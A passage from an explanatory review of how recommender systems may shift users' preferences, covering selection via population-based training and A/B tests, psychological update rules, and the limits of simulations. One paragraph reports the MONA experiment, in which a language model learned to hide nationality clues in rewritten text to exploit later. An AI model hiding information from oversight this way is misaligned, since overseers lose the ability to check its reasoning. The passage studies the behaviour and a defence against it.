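The model then rescales the interests to length 1. As a result, users become more interested in whatever the recommender puts at the top, whether or not they pick it, and they visit more often if they like it.

The experiment used 20 networks, each with its own copy of the same initial users. In one condition, the networks learned only from their own users. In the other, copies of the most accurate networks also replaced the least accurate ones every 10 steps, and each copy took over the users of the network it replaced. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with matching random seeds.

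Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and end up further from where they started, as measured by cosine distance. The mix of users changed faster too, and a single type typically accounted for nearly all visits after a few hundred steps. Interests also drifted without selection, because under the update rule any recommender moves users toward what it shows. The experiment can therefore show only whether selection increases the drift.

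Some of the increase could be a side effect of accuracy, because an accurate recommender shows users their favourite topic more consistently, which strengthens that interest. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Selection was associated with less drift at low accuracy and with more drift only when accuracy was above 60%. They take this as a sign that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

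This comparison is inconclusive because it pools all time steps, and drift accumulates over time. Networks under selection pass through low accuracies quickly, so they have had little time to change users' interests at that stage. The 60% threshold is also hard to interpret. With ten types of article and interest vectors of length 1, the choice rule printed in the paper gives each article at most a 24% chance of being picked, so no network could be right 60% of the time. The simulation probably used a rule that favors preferred articles more strongly.

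The result also held only when all user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Two attempts to hide the incentive again

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of acting for the future by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, a method they call context swapping. Under this method, a learner that cooperates benefits whichever learner comes next, which lowers its own rank. In both tests, cooperation or its equivalent fell nearly to the level of plain learners. The main exception was populations of ten with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also kept every one of the 30 Q-learning runs from failing.

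Swapping did not work for the news recommender. With selection, it made no significant difference to the drift, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the user population soon diverge, so a network adapted to one copy may be wrong for the next.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) repeated the news simulation with 100 random seeds and changed only the score used for selection. One version scored each network as if its users still had their initial interests. Another used the interests users would have had under random recommendations, the approximation of natural drift described earlier. In both versions, a network could no longer rise in the ranking by making its users more predictable.

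Users' interests drifted less under these scores than under ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. This is better evidence that selection itself adds drift, since the networks learned from clicks in the same way in each case. But the drift did not stop, and even random recommendations caused some. Farquhar and colleagues also found that context swapping reduced drift at first but eventually increased it because it made the networks more accurate.

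### Platforms as outer loops

Whether a deployed recommender is myopic therefore depends on both its training objective and the whole process used to select it. On a real platform, that process includes A/B tests, in which a company tests different versions of its system on randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one with the best results.

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode." The intuitive episode is the unit designers have in mind, such as one click or one session. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actually penalizes a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If a company trains on clicks but chooses between versions by how many users remain after three months, the incentivized episode may be closer to three months than to one click.

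Companies do choose between versions in this way. Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, describe how Meta tunes its systems for long-term outcomes. A typical ranking formula is

$$s(u,c) = \sum_i x_i\, f_i(u,c)$$

where each $f_i$ predicts one response of user $u$ to item $c$ and $x_i$ is its weight. Even if every prediction concerns an immediate response, repeated A/B tests can choose weights that improve long-term results. Meta's method tests many settings at once, combining experiments of a few hours or days with others that last weeks, and leads to more than 30 major launches a year. According to *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), some large short-video platforms pick the weights that correlate best with user retention and then adjust them in online experiments.

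In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) build such a hierarchy on purpose. A lower level learns from plentiful short-term feedback such as clicks, and a higher level learns from rarer outcomes such as weekly returns. They report that this makes all levels effectively optimize for the long term.

An ordinary A/B test does not swap contexts. Each group of users normally stays with one version throughout, so a version that makes its users more active gets credit for the increase. The test doesn't show whether they are more active because the recommendations suit them better or because their tastes have changed.

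Many tests are too short to capture slow changes, so companies use early results to predict later ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Its standard example uses seven days of engagement to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users six months later. The score is available after a week, but it rewards whatever is expected to raise activity at six months.

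An experiment with language models shows that a reward of this kind can undo the benefit of myopic training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, gave a model a two-step task: rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide clues to nationality in the first step to use in the second. It did not learn to do this when the researchers trained each step only on its own reward. But the hidden clues returned when they kept the training myopic and made the first step's reward depend on a later outcome, the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the text.

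It is unclear how strongly A/B testing pushes recommenders to change users. Carlsmith expects much weaker pressure from researchers trying different methods and keeping what works than from the training updates themselves. Population-based training copies entire networks every few steps, while an A/B test often decides only a few weights or a single feature. But Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (2025) models a company's successive launches as a form of gradient descent, in which each launch is a noisy step toward or away from the best value of a long-term metric.

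Selecting versions by their long-term results matters only when the short-term results favour a different version. The workshop participants considered outright reversals rare, and in an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. In one exception, YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, and watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. A company that keeps such a change accepts a loss now for a gain later, as a cooperating learner does in the test game. In this case, the change may well have been good for users.

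## How much do the results depend on the assumed psychology of the user?

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* explains that researchers can borrow an update rule from psychology or opinion research, or learn one from data. Most of the models described so far borrow their rules, and most of these rules make users like content more if it already suits them. But psychologists have also found that people get bored and that they return to their old tastes.

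To compare these possibilities, take the earlier user, with preferences of 0.60 for comedy and 0.80 for documentaries. The catalogue has one documentary series, (0, 1), and one comedy series, (1.1, 0), which engages people who like comedy slightly more than the documentary engages people who like documentaries. The user likes the comedy at 0.66 and the documentary at 0.80, so a greedy recommender that knows these values shows the documentary.

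The recommender keeps recommending the documentary forever under each of three rules for how the user's preferences change. If exposure reinforces liking, the user's rating of the documentary climbs from 0.80 to 1.00. If the user adapts back to a baseline and starts there, the rating stays at 0.80. If repetition causes mild boredom, it falls to 0.68.

### Three effects and their formulas

Mere exposure is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, write it as

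$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the preference vector, $v_t$ is the item shown and $\gamma$ is the step size. This is Lankireddy and colleagues' rule with a step size that doesn't shrink. With $\gamma = 0.1$, twenty showings of the documentary take the user's preferences from (0.60, 0.80) to about (0.07, 0.98).

The laboratory evidence includes a review of 200 studies, many of which used meaningless stimuli such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. An experiment by Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield, which showed people pictures of invented products, is more like recommendation. Each additional exposure to a product's proportions raised attractiveness ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

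Operant conditioning is learning from consequences, as when B. F. Skinner's rats learned to press a button that released food. Curmei and colleagues translate it into surprise. Users move toward an item that is better than they expected and toward its opposite if it is worse:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,|z_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(z_t)\,v_t - \pi_t\big), \qquad z_t = \arctan(r_t - \bar r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the rating and $\bar r_t$ is an average of past ratings, weighted toward recent ones. The difference is reversed in the paper's printed formula, which would attract users to whatever disappointed them, so the formula above follows the paper's text instead.

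Disappointment has a stronger effect than delight under this rule. If the user expected 0.50 and rates the documentary 0.80, their liking for it rises by about 0.006. If they expected 0.90, the surprise is a third as large, but their liking falls by 0.018, because the opposite of the documentary is much further away than the documentary is.

The evidence for this rule is the most indirect. In one experiment with simulated online shops, many people followed incentives such as lower shipping costs. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume this change in behaviour carries over to preferences.

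Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness to a baseline after a change. With a fixed baseline $\bar\pi$, the rule is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(\bar\pi - \pi_t)$$

The formula for these preferences does not include the item shown, so no recommender can influence them. The evidence comes from short experiments that measured happiness on a 100-point scale. Happiness fell by 4.5 points over three days for a sticker people had chosen, by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings of a painting, and by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into a song.

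These results don't match the formula very well. Under the formula, a user who starts at the baseline should not change, but people's enjoyment of the song and the painting fell from its starting level. That looks more like boredom with a particular item.

### Circling, oscillation and return

Curmei and colleagues simulated these rules with 1,000 items, each with two attributes drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The recommender estimated the user's preferences from noisy ratings. They tested greedy, random and softmax versions, and one that always showed the same item.

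Under mere exposure, the greedy recommender settled on one item and the user's preferences converged to it, much as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Curmei and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that a model is unlikely to match real observations if its users end up consuming one type of content almost exclusively. By that standard, their mere-exposure rule is implausible when combined with a greedy recommender.

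With softmax recommendations, the preferences never settled and kept circling around the space of items. Because the items are spread evenly in all directions, the average item shown points the same way as the user's preferences. Its distance from the centre depends on $\beta$, which sets how strongly the recommender favours high scores. The preferences move out to that distance, but no direction is better than any other, so nothing corrects the slight sideways push from each random pick. A higher $\beta$ keeps the user further from the centre, where the same push turns them by a smaller angle, so they circle more slowly. In Lankireddy and colleagues' work, users' preferences settled because the steps shrank and the small catalogues favoured particular directions.

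Operant conditioning made preferences oscillate, even with the greedy recommender. An item pleasantly surprises the user, who likes it more, and the recommender shows it again. Eventually the user's expectations catch up with their ratings. A small random disappointment then reduces their liking, and because expectations fall more slowly than ratings, the next showing disappoints them more. Their preferences shrink almost to zero before their expectations drop far enough for another item to surprise them pleasantly. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature and suggest that the formula may be wrong.

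In repeat simulations where the recommender knew the user's preferences exactly, softmax users still circled under mere exposure, and users still oscillated under operant conditioning. The patterns therefore come mainly from the preference update rule rather than from errors in the recommender's estimates.

Other runs combined the effects. Adding adaptation to mere exposure made users move less and stay closer to their baseline, while adding it to operant conditioning confined the oscillations to the baseline's direction. Combining mere exposure with operant conditioning at first produced a path similar to that of mere exposure, but halving the strength of mere exposure brought back the oscillations.

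Adaptation has to be fairly strong to protect a user from a greedy recommender. In the combined runs, adaptation had a step size of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for mere exposure in the basic runs. With those values, the user in the thought experiment would settle at about (0.05, 0.98), almost as far from the start as without adaptation. With equal step sizes, the user would settle halfway, at (0.30, 0.90).

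A pull toward a baseline also lets users undo drift. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* cites hedonic adaptation to argue that people can return to their original opinions by consuming less. In simulations for *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user with an opinion of −1 received only content with a position of 1. The platform did best when the user kept clicking at the same rate. It did worst when the user clicked less and less, which let their opinion return to its starting point.

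Circling can also make a manipulative recommender look good. Curmei and colleagues tested a softmax recommender that shows only items in the direction its estimate of the user last moved. It pushes the user around the circle faster, so the user consumes a greater variety of items and still rates them highly. It beat ordinary softmax on both engagement and diversity for users whose preferences followed the mere-exposure effect, but did worse for users with fixed preferences.

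### When repetition lowers liking

None of the three formulas lets a user tire of one particular item. Liu and colleagues' satiation model, described earlier with a listener and two songs, does this by giving each item its own level of boredom:

$$s_{t+1} = \gamma\,(s_t + u_t), \qquad \mu_t = b - \lambda s_t$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the recommender shows the item and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the user's liking for the item before any boredom, and $\mu_t$ is the current liking. The parameter $\gamma$ is the share of boredom that remains after each step, and $\lambda$ sets how much boredom lowers liking.

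The thought experiment uses $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.12$ for both series. The documentary's value falls from 0.80 to 0.74 after one showing, 0.71 after two and 0.68 in the long run. That is still above the comedy's 0.66, so the greedy recommender never switches to the comedy.

A planner would sometimes show a comedy, as in the example with two songs. If it repeatedly shows two documentaries and then a comedy, the user's average rating is 0.70 instead of 0.68. *A Taste for Variety* (2024) similarly finds, in a more general setting, that a repeating pattern of consumption is optimal when an activity becomes less rewarding the more often a person does it.

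The planner also changes the user's likings less. Each showing adds the same amount of boredom, so the total across the two series is eventually the same under any schedule. The greedy recommender puts all of the boredom on the documentary, which moves the likings 0.12 from where they started. The planner spreads it over both series, which leaves them about 0.09 to 0.10 away.

Under reinforcement, the same planner would instead show only comedies, because a user who has come to love comedy rates this series 1.21, while the documentary's rating can never exceed 1.00. The early losses are worth accepting if the horizon is at least 12 steps. The planner then moves the user's likings by 0.97 in the long run, compared with 0.69 for the greedy recommender.

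How much a planner gains over a greedy recommender depends on how the simulated user gets bored. *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (Warlop, Lazaric and Mary, 2018) compared the two when both had exact knowledge of the simulated user. In a simulator based on film ratings, the planner's average rating was 3.555 and the greedy recommender's was 3.536, a difference of about half a percent. In another, based on 15 days of clicks on two versions of an advertising display, the planner got about 21% more clicks. Some of that lead may not be real, because the simulator has a separate estimated click rate for each of 1,024 possible histories, and a planner steers toward the histories with the highest estimates, including any that are high by chance.

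Planning the whole sequence may not be necessary. In an experiment with five items and 30 steps, Liu and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to find the best full plan. Planning 1 to 15 steps ahead took less than two seconds and produced similar rewards.

A myopic recommender can also get some of the benefit from a rule against repeating items too soon. Zvi and Kaminka (2026), in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, report a trial of such a system with 34 users of ElliQ, a home robot that suggests activities to older people. Users accepted 61% of suggestions after two weeks and 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% for ElliQ's existing system. Zvi and Kaminka take this as evidence that boredom matters, but the existing system also limited repetition, so the improvement may simply reflect what the new system learned about each user's favourite activities.

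### What survives all three rules?

The table gives the long-run results of the thought experiment. The likings under satiation are averages over the planner's three-step cycle.

| Rule | Greedy recommender shows | Liking for comedy and documentary | Planner shows | Liking for comedy and documentary | Which moves the user further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Documentaries | 0.00 and 1.00 | Comedies | 1.21 and 0.00 | Planner |
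| Adaptation | Documentaries | 0.66 and 0.80 | Documentaries | 0.66 and 0.80 | Neither |
| Satiation | Documentaries | 0.66 and 0.68 | Two documentaries, then a comedy | 0.62 and 0.72 | Greedy recommender |

A myopic recommender moves preferences under reinforcement and satiation, in opposite directions, but not under pure adaptation. A planner moves them further than a myopic recommender only under reinforcement, and even that result depends on the baseline. Under reinforcement, random recommendations would bring the average user to the midpoint between the myopic and planning outcomes, so both are equally far from that baseline. Under satiation, the myopic outcome is still further from the random baseline than the planning outcome is.

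Some results hold under all three rules. A planner given the exact rule never gets less engagement than a greedy recommender, because it can always make the same choices if no others would get more. Likings also stay within fixed limits, unlike the self-reinforcing interests in Jiang and colleagues' model.

The greedy recommender's identical behaviour is less general because it depends on the boredom being mild. If $\lambda$ were above 0.14, the documentary would eventually fall below the comedy, and the greedy recommender would switch between them too.

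### Which rule fits real behaviour?

Reinforcement and satiation may be two parts of one curve. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites a meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles, which found that liking typically rises with the first exposures and then falls.

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, fitted a curve of this shape to data from the music service Deezer. They represent each song by its distance from the listener. Every play brings the song closer, and the effect fades with time:

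$$d_t = \max\Big(d_0 - \lambda \sum_j (t - t_j + c)^{-1/2},\; 0\Big)$$

where $d_0$ is the initial distance, $t_j$ is the time of an earlier play and $c$ limits the effect of very recent ones. Interest is a quadratic function of this distance and peaks somewhere in the middle. A song that starts out too unfamiliar therefore gains from repetition, while one that is already familiar loses.

Sguerra and colleagues criticise the mere-exposure rule of Curmei and colleagues because it moves the user's whole preference vector toward a new interest, which weakens the old ones, even though people can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. In Sguerra and colleagues' own model, playing a song changes only the user's distance to that song.

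The test was to predict whether a listener would play at least 80% of a song the next time it came up. The rise-and-fall model was right 64.3% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The best alternative, which predicted that listeners would do what they did last time, scored 59.9%, 4.4 percentage points lower. Three other methods scored about 58%. None of the alternatives was a pure reinforcement or adaptation rule. The rise-and-fall model also learns a detailed description of each listener and song, so some of its lead may come from that rather than from the shape of the curve.

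The raw data partly support the same rise and fall. When Sguerra and colleagues grouped songs by how often a listener eventually encountered them, interest rose and then fell in three of the four groups. In the group with the fewest repetitions, it only fell. The method itself produces part of the later decline, because each listening record ends around when the listener loses interest.

Music services can still benefit from reinforcement. *Impatient Bandits* reports that Spotify increased engagement in repeated A/B tests by using the habit forecasts mentioned earlier. The first plays of a new podcast may fall on the rising part of the curve.

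Ratings change with repetition in different ways for different film genres. Warlop and colleagues sorted MovieLens users' ratings by time and calculated how often each user had recently rated the same genre. As this number increased, average ratings fell for comedy, action and thrillers, but first rose and then fell for drama. A straight line therefore explained none of the variation in drama's averages, while a quadratic curve explained 77%. More complex curves explained between 79% and 91% for the four genres. These figures describe averages, which are much easier to fit than one person's ratings, and the dates show when users entered their ratings rather than when they watched the films.

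For short videos, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, combined reinforcement and satiation in one formula:

$$p = aC - \tfrac{1}{2}bC^2 + wCT$$

where $p$ is a preference score, $C$ is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video and $T$ stands for earlier watching in the same session. A positive $w$ means that earlier watching makes the current video more rewarding. They fitted the formula to about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers and to data on 1,411 users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou, nearly all of whom had been shown the same 3,327 videos. The estimate of $w$ was positive in both, and they put the peak before fatigue at 6.7 and 4.9 minutes. In data from an online shop, the effect almost disappeared.

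This is weak evidence that watching changes preferences. The preference score includes the share of the video that the user watched, so watch time appears on both sides of the equation. With the paper's settings, each video in the sum for $T$ counts only a tenth as much as the one before it, so $T$ mostly reflects a single video rather than a build-up over the session. The peak in the formula concerns time spent on the current video, although it is interpreted in the paper as the duration of addiction.

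Other work on real behaviour drops the assumption that a user's preferences settle at a single point. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok data, reports that users like changes of topic and that their interests never converge. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model in which Netflix users' tastes depend on everything they have watched, and which can be estimated for millions of users.

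Logs like these can't separate the effect of a recommendation from the reasons the user received it. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by randomly assigning readers to read the same 50 comics in one of two orders. One group of 40 rotated through five series, while the other 38 read ten comics from one series before moving to the next. If preferences were fixed, the two groups' average ratings should have been about the same.

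Readers who rotated gave higher ratings to three of the series. The largest difference was 0.57 points on a nine-point scale, for liberal political cartoons. The other two series showed no significant difference. On average, the results are evidence for satiation over reinforcement within a session of less than half an hour.

Preferences differed with how often people read comics, which the average does not show. Infrequent readers preferred rotation for every series, by up to 1.48 points, while daily readers preferred repetition for every series, by up to 0.69 points. If this difference is real, a planner should vary content for infrequent readers and repeat it for daily readers. But each of the four subgroups had only 16 to 23 people, and a few generous raters in one subgroup could raise its scores for all five series.

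## What can a simulation of this kind establish about real users?

A simulation can support three kinds of claim about an effect: that it can happen, that one design causes more of it than another given certain assumptions about users, and that it has a certain magnitude among real people. Each kind needs more evidence than the one before, and most drift simulations support only the first two.

*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two older models at opposite ends of this range. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay and calibrated its pumps with measurements from the bay. The model suggested that a proposed dam would do serious ecological damage without making the city's water supply more stable. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation included almost nothing about real cities. It showed that a preference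 for similar neighbours is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods, which makes it evidence of one possible cause.

Most models of preference drift are closer to Schelling's. The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of study can support.

| Kind of study | Example | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem about an assumed update rule | Dean and Morgenstern | The effect must occur if users follow the rule |
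| Simulation with invented users | Evans and Kasirzadeh | The effect is possible |
| Different recommenders tested on the same invented users | Carroll and colleagues | One design causes more drift, for users like these |
| Simulation that starts from real records | Mansoury and colleagues | One design has a larger effect, with a realistic start but assumed responses |
| Model fitted to real behaviour | Sguerra and colleagues | One rule predicts behaviour better than others |
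| Randomized experiment on people | Leqi and colleagues | The effect has a certain size, for the people and period tested |

Real starting data can make a simulation look more realistic than it is. Mansoury and colleagues began with a million real film ratings, but they had to invent the rule for how users accepted new films. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), simulations of online shops typically base users' tastes on ad hoc assumptions or on platform data.

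### Judging simulations as experiments

Winecoff and colleagues argue that researchers should judge most simulations by the standards of laboratory experiments. An experiment can be useful without resembling everyday life, because its purpose is to isolate a cause. But its measures have to be clear enough for others to compare results, and Winecoff and colleagues think much of the literature doesn't meet this standard.

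Their main example is four simulations of "filter bubbles", by Jiang and colleagues, Chaney and colleagues, Mansoury and colleagues, and Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar in 2020. Besides measuring different things, the studies used different items, recommenders and rules for users, so nobody can tell which difference explains their conflicting conclusions. Aridor and colleagues mainly measured change within one user, but they also measured overlap between users and, like Chaney and colleagues, found that recommendations make users more alike.

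Winecoff and colleagues ask researchers to report a few shared measures, use standard implementations and publish their code. These steps would make simulations easier to compare, but they can't show that a model of the user is right. Their paper has no explicit procedure for varying the assumptions or checking them against real data. In *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (2022), Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues also complain of a lack of standards and comparative studies, which often makes it impossible to learn how to validate a model properly.

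*Recommendation System Simulations* (Chaney, 2021) concentrates on two assumptions. One is the choice model, where a small change can alter the results drastically. The earlier user likes documentaries at 0.80, comedies at 0.60 and the option of picking nothing at 0. Under the conditional logit, this user picks the documentary 44% of the time. Multiplying all the likings by 10 raises the figure to 88%, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 34%, close to a random pick. The ranking of the items is the same in all three cases.

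Chaney suggests borrowing tested choice models from economics and marketing, and thinks that "satisficing" may suit recommenders best. A satisficing user goes down the list and takes the first item that is good enough. If the user above accepts anything with a liking of at least 0.5, they take whichever of the two items comes first. If the threshold is 0.7, they always take the documentary. The recommender's ordering therefore determines the user's choice at the lower threshold but has no effect on it at the higher one.

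The other assumption is about how users find things the system did not recommend. Chaney cites an estimate that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations. If that is right, a simulation in which all browsing comes from recommendations overstates the recommender's contribution at least fourfold. A simulator could include search, friends and new releases as separate sources, but each would need its own model. Chaney also wants comparisons with systems that a company could deploy, which rules out a recommender with perfect knowledge of its users.

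People who build simulators mostly accept these limits. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) defends simulation because researchers can change one factor at a time, while real platforms differ in too many ways. It also acknowledges that much work remains on tuning and validating simulations. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) calls accurate simulation "obviously fraught" but considers it one of the few ways to attempt recommendation that truly optimizes a reward.

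*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns that success in a simulation does not justify claims about real-world performance, but argues that simulations can catch problems before deployment. Similarly, if a planner manipulates simulated users, its designers have a reason to check whether it also manipulates real users. They learn much less if it doesn't, because real users may have weaknesses that the simulation leaves out.

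### A result that depended on one line of code

Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulations of recommenders and related systems before building T-RECS. Twelve had used custom software, and there was very little consistency in what they measured. To test T-RECS, the researchers rebuilt the simulation by Chaney and colleagues from its published description, without asking for the original code. They ran it 400 times for each algorithm and got the same general pattern but different numbers.

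The replication took months because the description left many details open. For example, it was unclear whether a new item randomly added to a user's list would stay there at later steps. Lucherini and colleagues tried many interpretations and kept the one whose results best matched the original. This makes the replication weaker evidence than it seems, since they partly selected for agreement.

Chaney and colleagues paired users by the algorithm's representation of them, but the replication team at first paired them by their true preferences. Winecoff and colleagues report that this changed one line of code among hundreds. It reversed the conclusion for two algorithms. When users were paired by true preferences, matrix factorization and the algorithm that matches item attributes made them less alike than ideal recommendations would, instead of more alike.

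Suppose Ana and Ben love documentaries and Carl loves comedies, but a recommendation algorithm wrongly represents Ana as similar to Carl. Compared with an ideal recommender, it shows Ana and Carl more of the same items, and Ana and Ben fewer. The algorithm therefore seems to homogenize users if a researcher pairs Ana with Carl, but seems to do the opposite if the researcher pairs her with Ben.

Lucherini and colleagues had a similar problem with definitions when they extended the simulation to include creators who adapt their work to what users consume. Each creator's output narrowed under every recommender, even the random one. The average distance between what different users consumed grew under all but the ideal recommender, so users became less alike, but they interpret this as homogenization.

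They also repeated a simulation by Goel and colleagues of how posts spread on Twitter, which the original team had compared with billions of real events. At the setting that best fitted the real data, about one post in a thousand became popular in both versions. A simulation can come closer to showing how large an effect is here, because researchers can count how often people share a post but can't count preferences.

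### Different preferences, same choices

Even unlimited data on choices may not reveal preferences. Suppose a user choosing between a comedy and a documentary picks the comedy 55% of the time in May and 73% in June. Under the logit model, these probabilities depend only on the difference in how much the user likes the two, multiplied by $\beta$, the consistency of the user's choices. If $\beta$ is 1 in both months, the difference in liking has grown from 0.2 to 1.0, which is preference drift. But the percentages would be the same if the difference stayed at 0.2 and $\beta$ rose from 1 to 5, perhaps because the user started to choose more carefully. No number of choices can separate the two explanations. Statisticians call the difference in liking unidentifiable because different values of it would produce the same data.

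Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in estimating the preferences of many users. If half of all choices are comedies, every user might be indifferent, or half of them might love comedies and the other half hate them. Researchers could normally tell these cases apart by watching each person choose several times, but this doesn't work if preferences can change between choices. Someone who picks a comedy, then a documentary, then another comedy could be indifferent throughout or could have changed their mind twice.

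They solve this by assuming that the choice model is known and learning only how preferences change. They considered learning both together, but the standard algorithm requires the user's hidden state to change linearly and to have a known number of dimensions. They don't expect either to be true of real users.

### Learning the update rule from logs

The method starts with records of what users saw and chose. A neural network takes a user's history and produces a probability distribution over their next preferences. The assumed choice model turns this distribution into a prediction of which item the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices.

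Researchers can then use the network to test a new recommender before any real user sees it. The recommender produces a slate, the network simulates a user's choice, and both go into the history for the next step. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how preferences would change.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on their simulated users. The network estimated preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the true update rule. It also did well when the choice model had the wrong values of $\beta$, though its estimates worsened as those values became less accurate. Less accurate choice models also predicted choices less well, so researchers could use poor predictions as a warning sign with real data. But there would be no warning if two choice models predicted equally well, as in the example of May and June.

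The researchers next had the network forecast drift under a recommender that shows random slates, which was not in its training data. The forecast resembled the true drift, but the training data included very similar recommendations. In half of the training runs, the system showed the same evenly mixed slate as the random recommender 80% of the time. By chance, about 400 of the 7,500 training runs would have contained only that slate.

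The network was less reliable at estimating the size of the drift caused by a planner. For the planner trained without a drift penalty, the true gap between the items' value under current and natural-drift preferences was 8.58, but the network estimated it at 3.53, less than half the true value. In this test, the network still supported the comparison between planners, giving both planners with a penalty a better overall score than both planners without one.

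Carroll and colleagues warn that real preferences may depend on a user's beliefs about the world, so the method might need much more, and more varied, data than it did in their simulation. They also treat a preference as whatever explains behaviour at the moment, which may miss a person's longer-term wishes. In any real log, earlier recommenders have already influenced the users. The researchers trained further networks to infer users' initial preferences and predict what would have happened under a different recommender, but these predictions were somewhat less accurate.

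### Bots and users with tastes

Researchers who audit a platform from outside often use automated accounts that click on whatever the recommender suggests. Such audits have found that YouTube leads these accounts to more extreme content, while studies of what real users watch suggest that recommendations are not the main way people reach it. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain how both findings could be true.

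The simulation has 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. Extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. At each step, the recommender finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to the current user's and offers 20 items based on what those ten consumed. The simulation first runs with users who pick items in proportion to how much they value them. It then follows new users, who start with one item in their history.

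When the new users picked at random from the recommendations, as a bot might, they saw more and more extreme content wherever they started. For those who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so a bot that picked at random from the whole catalogue would see a smaller share.

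In the other condition, the new users picked according to their tastes. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the results with what each user would consume if they could choose from the entire catalogue in proportion to value. For user $i$ and topic $q$, that share is

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j} m_{ij}}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the value of item $j$ to the user. They call a topic amplified if the user consumes more of it than this. On average, users consumed less extreme content than this benchmark. Most users didn't want it when the recommender offered it, and those who did want it got less than they would have chosen for themselves.

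The explanation depends on how niche the content is, not on its politics, and the paper suggests that videos about Japanese carpentry could follow the same pattern. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues liken the model to an "existence proof", and they did not test other parameter values. The model therefore shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that this explanation accounts for them on YouTube.

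The model is also of little use for studying preference drift, because its users' tastes never change. If watching an extreme video made a user like such videos more, users with tastes might behave more like the bots. The paper mentions preferences shaped by the recommender as a possible extension. The paper's criticism of bots does apply to simulations such as the one by Noordeh and colleagues, in which users accept every recommendation.

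### Users played by language models

*PersonaAct* (2026) also criticizes automated accounts for their unrealistic behaviour and replaces them with language models that play particular kinds of user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 20,000 such users to compare four recommenders over 15 rounds. A language model writes each simulated user's profile from a real person's Amazon history. In every round the user picks one product from a list, and at intervals the language model reviews the choices and rewrites the profile. The two recommenders that generate an item's code piece by piece generally kept recommendations more varied than the two that score items directly.

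A simulation like this still assumes an update rule. The rule is in the prompt and in whatever the language model learned from its training data, so researchers can't inspect it as they could a formula. Yang and colleagues' simulated users also have to pick something in every round, so they can't reject the whole list.

Some comparisons with human data are encouraging. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated users with real A/B tests of food recommendations, and reports a closer match to human preferences and behaviour when the language model has a realistic account of the user's daily life. It mostly checks ratings, actions and engagement, so simulated users could pass even if their tastes changed differently from those of real users. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) reproduces a narrowing of what users see,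 but does not test its remedies on live systems.

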